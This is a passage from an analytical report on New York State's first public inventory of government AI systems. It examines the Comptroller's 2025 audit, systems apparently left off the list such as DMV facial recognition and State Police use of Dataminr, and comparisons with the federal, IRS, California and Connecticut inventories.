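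### The Comptroller's audit

State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of New York's AI governance on 3 April 2025, almost nine months before the first inventory appeared. The auditors examined the ITS policy and the use of AI at the Office for the Aging and the departments of Corrections, Motor Vehicles and Transportation. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2024, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*.

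The auditors found that more than a year after ITS issued a policy calling for an inventory, it did not have one and was still developing a process for creating it. According to a law blog's account of the audit, NYPPL's *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a* (2025), ITS learned about AI in the meantime when an agency asked to buy something or came to ITS for support. ITS managers described much the same channels to union representatives in July 2024 and said they would create a form to collect agencies' uses of AI, according to the minutes in PEF's *ITS Labor Management AI Sub Committee meeting* (2024). Purchase requests reveal little about software that an agency already runs, and an agency that does not think of a product as AI may not mention it.

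The auditors found doubts at three of the four agencies about what counted as AI. The Office for the Aging was unsure whether the policy covered its companion robots, which it did. Motor Vehicles had written its own definition of AI and decided that its facial recognition software did not meet it. A vendor for Transportation told the auditors that its product used AI for other clients but not for the department, and the auditors could not determine whether this was true.

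None of the four agencies kept a formal inventory, and none had trained employees on the risk of inaccurate or biased results. The eight-page ITS policy offered little help, with only two sentences on managing bias and a referral to federal guidelines for details. Zou reports that the auditors described training as "non-existent" and predicted that the coming inventory would not identify "all AI use cases".

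ITS replied that it was reviewing the recommendations and preparing training materials. Its spokesperson, Scott Reif, told Government Technology that the state's first chief AI officer, Shreya Amin, was already building a governance framework. ITS had announced her appointment a month earlier. According to WRGB's *Comptroller*, a local television report, the Office for the Aging said it had not initially known about the policy. The office agreed to act on the findings, as did Corrections and Transportation. Motor Vehicles disputed most of the findings but accepted the recommendations, including one to review its facial recognition system with ITS.

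The audit is good evidence of why agencies might leave systems out, but it cannot show that they did. It examined four of roughly 100 agencies, and its evidence ends thirteen months before ITS published the inventory. In between, ITS revised the policy and began collecting entries. The Office for the Aging, one of the audit's problem cases, did report its robots.

Comptroller DiNapoli wrote in an op-ed, reproduced in Randall's *New York State needs better oversight* (2025), that the new transparency law would work only if agencies implemented it consistently and "rigorous oversight" backed it up. He also planned to propose a bill requiring regular, independent audits of agencies' AI, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). Section 103-e does not provide for such audits.

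### The missing systems

In July 2026 Zou reported that the inventory omitted several AI programs known from other sources. This method finds only systems that have been mentioned publicly, so the inventory may omit others.

| Missing from the inventory | Response | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition at Motor Vehicles | Told auditors it was not AI; did not reply to Zou | Should have been listed |
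| Dataminr at the State Police | Used "for notifications only"; did not say whether it had reported it | Withheld or unreported; the public record does not settle which |
| A subcontractor's software for the Office of Children and Family Services | No comment | Possibly outside the law, depending on how the subcontractor uses it |
| Chatbots in seven county social services departments | Onondaga did not take part; six counties did not reply | Outside the law |
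| Any AI run by the Division of Criminal Justice Services | ITS determined that it had none | Outside the law, if ITS was right |
| Local police technology bought with state grants | The division does not track AI use by grant recipients | Outside the law |

The Department of Motor Vehicles' facial recognition software is the strongest example of a system that should be on the list. It compares licence photographs to catch people who apply under a false identity. The department has used it since 2008 according to WRGB, or since 2010 according to Zou. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 103-E* lists computer vision among the technologies the statute covers, and a suspected match is an assessment of an individual that could lead to a fraud investigation.

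It is less clear whether ITS ever ruled on the software. Government Technology reports that the department's exemption went against "a determination from ITS". NYPPL refers only to ITS's written definition, which covers systems that make recommendations from digital images, and adds that the department had not consulted ITS. The department may have consulted ITS after the audit, and ITS may have agreed with it or withheld the entry, but neither the department nor ITS has said so. Withholding the whole entry would protect little, because the program's existence is already public.

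Deputy Comptroller Tina Kim told WRGB that the Department of Motor Vehicles had "probably the best program that we saw". The department had its own AI policies and a governance committee, but because it used a different definition of AI, it never applied those controls to facial recognition, one of its most consequential systems.

State contract records show that both the State Police and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services use Dataminr, the threat monitor. The division appears in the inventory, but the State Police do not, although they have invested heavily in AI over the past decade, according to Zou. A State Police spokesperson said the agency uses Dataminr for notifications and "not for criminal investigations".

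That answer does not exempt the software from the law. The statutory test covers emergency services as well as policing, and an alert can influence where officers go. However, a police force could have a better case than a civilian agency for asking ITS to withhold an entry, because the Freedom of Information Law exempts some law-enforcement records. The contract is already public, which weakens the argument for hiding the product's name but not necessarily for hiding how officers use it. Neither ITS nor the State Police would say whether the force had submitted any systems for review. If it had, ITS may have withheld them lawfully, but otherwise the State Police probably broke the reporting rule.

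The Office of Children and Family Services has publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers, according to Zou. Section 103-e does not mention contractors, but the first edition of the NYS Office of Information Technology Services' AI policy covered systems that third parties managed or hosted on an agency's behalf. Software that the subcontractor bought to train its own staff might not fit that description.

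The agency could also argue that training is internal. This would be reasonable if caseworkers used the software only to rehearse interviews with invented families. If it analyzed real interviews as they happened and gave caseworkers the next questions to ask, it could influence decisions about child welfare, one of the statute's examples. The agency has not explained which of these is closer to how the software is used.

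Seven county social services departments (Chenango, Clinton, Greene, Jefferson, Onondaga, Orleans and Oswego) use chatbots to handle calls, which increased after changes to who qualifies for food assistance and other benefits. These chatbots may well affect the public, since a wrong answer could discourage someone from claiming food benefits. But the law requires reports from state agencies, which section 101, as the New York State Senate publishes it, defines as bodies "of the state". When the legislature wants to include counties, it can name them, as it did in the law of December 2025. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 501*, which comes from that law, lists "a county, city, town or village" separately from the state.

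The AI policy could still apply to a county working in a state-run system, but these chatbots are proprietary products. Onondaga told Zou that it had notified the state's Office of Temporary and Disability Assistance about its chatbot, but that is not the same as reporting it to ITS. If Onondaga is the only one of the seven to join the second round, readers could wrongly conclude that the other six have no chatbots.

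The omission of the Division of Criminal Justice Services is the only one for which an agency has cited an ITS decision, which found that the division used no qualifying products. ITS has not published its reasoning, which matters because the division also maintains intelligence centres that receive data from local police equipment. A centre might not use AI itself if it only stored licence plate numbers read by someone else's cameras, but it almost certainly would if it used a trained model to search those records for suspicious patterns.

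The division runs a grant program, LETECH, that pays for local police technology such as drones and gunshot detectors. Governor Hochul announced another $75 million for it in July 2026. LETECH has also paid for AI licence plate readers, which have provoked protests in several communities, partly because local police have used the camera feeds to help federal immigration authorities. Local police forces are not state agencies, and the first edition of the AI policy expressly did not govern "non-agency uses of AI". The inventory can therefore lawfully omit the readers even though the state paid for them. The division does not track how grant recipients use AI, so it could not give the legislature a list if asked.

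On this evidence, one omission looks like a breach, one could be either a breach or lawful, and most of the others are probably not covered by the law. The agencies therefore seem less at fault than the length of the list might suggest. The stronger criticism is of the law's coverage, because a New Yorker stopped by local police or turned away by a county chatbot has no reason to care which level of government runs the software.

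### The state's defence and its critics

Rai acknowledged at the February budget hearing that 19 systems seemed low. Rai was unsure whether ITS had withheld any submissions, and added, "That's why I would guess the list is smaller than it should be." Critics can fairly cite this as a concession from the official responsible for the list, but not as an admission that agencies broke the law, because Rai was guessing that entries had been lawfully withheld. It is strange that Rai had to guess six weeks after publication, since ITS receives the entries and decides which to withhold.

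ITS has not disclosed how many systems agencies submitted, how many it judged not to qualify, or how many it withheld. These three figures would help show how complete the inventory is. Reif did not tell Zou how many agencies had submitted systems either. Publishing these totals would not identify any system or help an attacker.

Senator Gonzalez blames Governor Hochul for weakening the LOADinG Act and objects that the state may withhold details from the published list. Gonzalez told Zou that transparency "has to be a priority" with trust in government so low. The Motor Vehicles case supports the complaint about the weakened law. The 2024 act covered software that used algorithms to support human decisions, whether or not it was AI, so the department could not have exempted facial recognition just by arguing that it wasn't AI. The complaint is less relevant to the county chatbots and local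 police cameras, because the original act did not cover local governments.

Reif replied that New York has "an extraordinary record" of promoting safe and transparent AI and that ITS takes its responsibility seriously. Kassie White, a spokesperson for Hochul, said the governor was committed to making agencies transparent about AI that directly affects the public. Neither statement addresses a particular system missing from the inventory. A better defence is that this was a first attempt, the law is narrower than many people assume, and ITS has since given agencies more training and documentation.

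### Comparison with the federal inventory

Both Gonzalez and Langevin told Zou that the federal government had done better. Federal agencies disclosed roughly 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, compared with New York's 19 systems. These numbers do not measure the same thing, however. Federal agencies must list AI uses in general, including tools that only employees see. They may leave out certain research, sensitive uses and some common commercial products.

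Rules that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 also require federal agencies to identify "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. New York's threshold is lower because software only has to "meaningfully influence" the outcome. A score that helps an investigator decide which file to open first could meet New York's test without being high-impact under the federal one. New York's list is narrow mainly because it leaves out internal tools.

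The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, offers a closer comparison. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the IRS's internal inventory in *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). In June 2025 the inventory listed 126 active AI uses. Of these, 77 were still in development, and 14 were in operation but served internal efficiency, such as chatbots that answer employees' questions about IT. The other 35 were in operation and concerned tax enforcement or services to taxpayers, which is roughly what New York's test would cover. The IRS alone thus had nearly twice as many such uses as all of New York's agencies disclosed, although the 35 may include uses that the IRS keeps from the public.

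The IRS keeps many of its 126 AI uses from the public. It had marked 65 as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. Only 25 of the remaining 61 appeared in the inventory that the Treasury, its parent department, published in January 2026. IRS officials told GAO that the Treasury or the units responsible for the uses had asked to withhold some of them. Others may have ended before then, since the IRS was losing staff and cancelling contracts.

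Even the internal inventory had gaps similar to those in New York's. It had omitted AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and in June 2025 it still lacked several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. Officials responsible for the missing tools knew about the AI rules but did not realise that they applied to contracted products. In ID.me's case, they did not know that the contractor was using AI. GAO also found that 62 entries had at least one quality problem, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit.

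Langevin's point about multi-stage federal review also needs qualifying, because the IRS suspended its centralised reviews in March 2025 and did not restore them until February 2026, for high-impact uses. One agency may not be typical of the whole federal government, but the IRS case shows that detailed federal rules do not guarantee a complete list.

The IRS's early record is more encouraging for New York. Its first inventory, in August 2022, listed ten uses. GAO found another 43 that the IRS had begun before then but did not add to its internal inventory until 2023 or later, partly because the requirements changed and partly because word of them spread slowly. New York's first list may be similarly incomplete, and it will improve only if someone looks for the missing uses.

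GAO suggested that the IRS search its contracts for terms associated with AI, and that it list sensitive police tools in outline on its main internal list while keeping the details in a separate one. ITS could use both methods. In New York, a contract search would have found the State Police's use of Dataminr, since the public evidence of that use comes from contracts. An outline entry would let ITS count a sensitive system without revealing how it works.

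### California and Connecticut

Other states' inventories differ as much in what they cover.

| Inventory | What belongs on it | Tools that only employees use |
|---|---|---|
| New York | AI that may directly affect the public | Left out |
| Federal government | AI uses in general, with high-impact ones identified | Included, with some exceptions |
| Connecticut | All AI systems that any state agency uses | Included |
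| California | High-risk uses | Included only if high-risk |

According to Zou, California reported that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way in 2025, despite public controversies over several programs. Agencies could still have used AI that California does not define as high-risk. The California Department of Technology's *Summary of Changes to the State Administrative Manual* describes one state rule that requires an inventory of high-risk generative AI for the legislature. A model that only scores benefit claims for fraud generates no text or images, so it would fall outside that rule however risky it was. It is unclear whether the report of zero came from this rule or a broader one. Either way, New York could list a translation tool or a companion robot that California would not have to count.

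Connecticut's law is much broader. It requires a yearly inventory of all systems that employ AI and "are used by any state agency", according to the State of Connecticut's *Executive Branch Artificial Intelligence System Inventory*. Its definition of AI begins almost exactly like the federal one, with systems that work in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight or that learn from experience. Connecticut agencies do not have to decide whether a system affects the public, so they have one less reason to leave it out. Under such a rule, New York's Motor Vehicles department could still have argued that facial recognition was not AI, but no agency could have omitted a grant-ranking model because only its staff used it.
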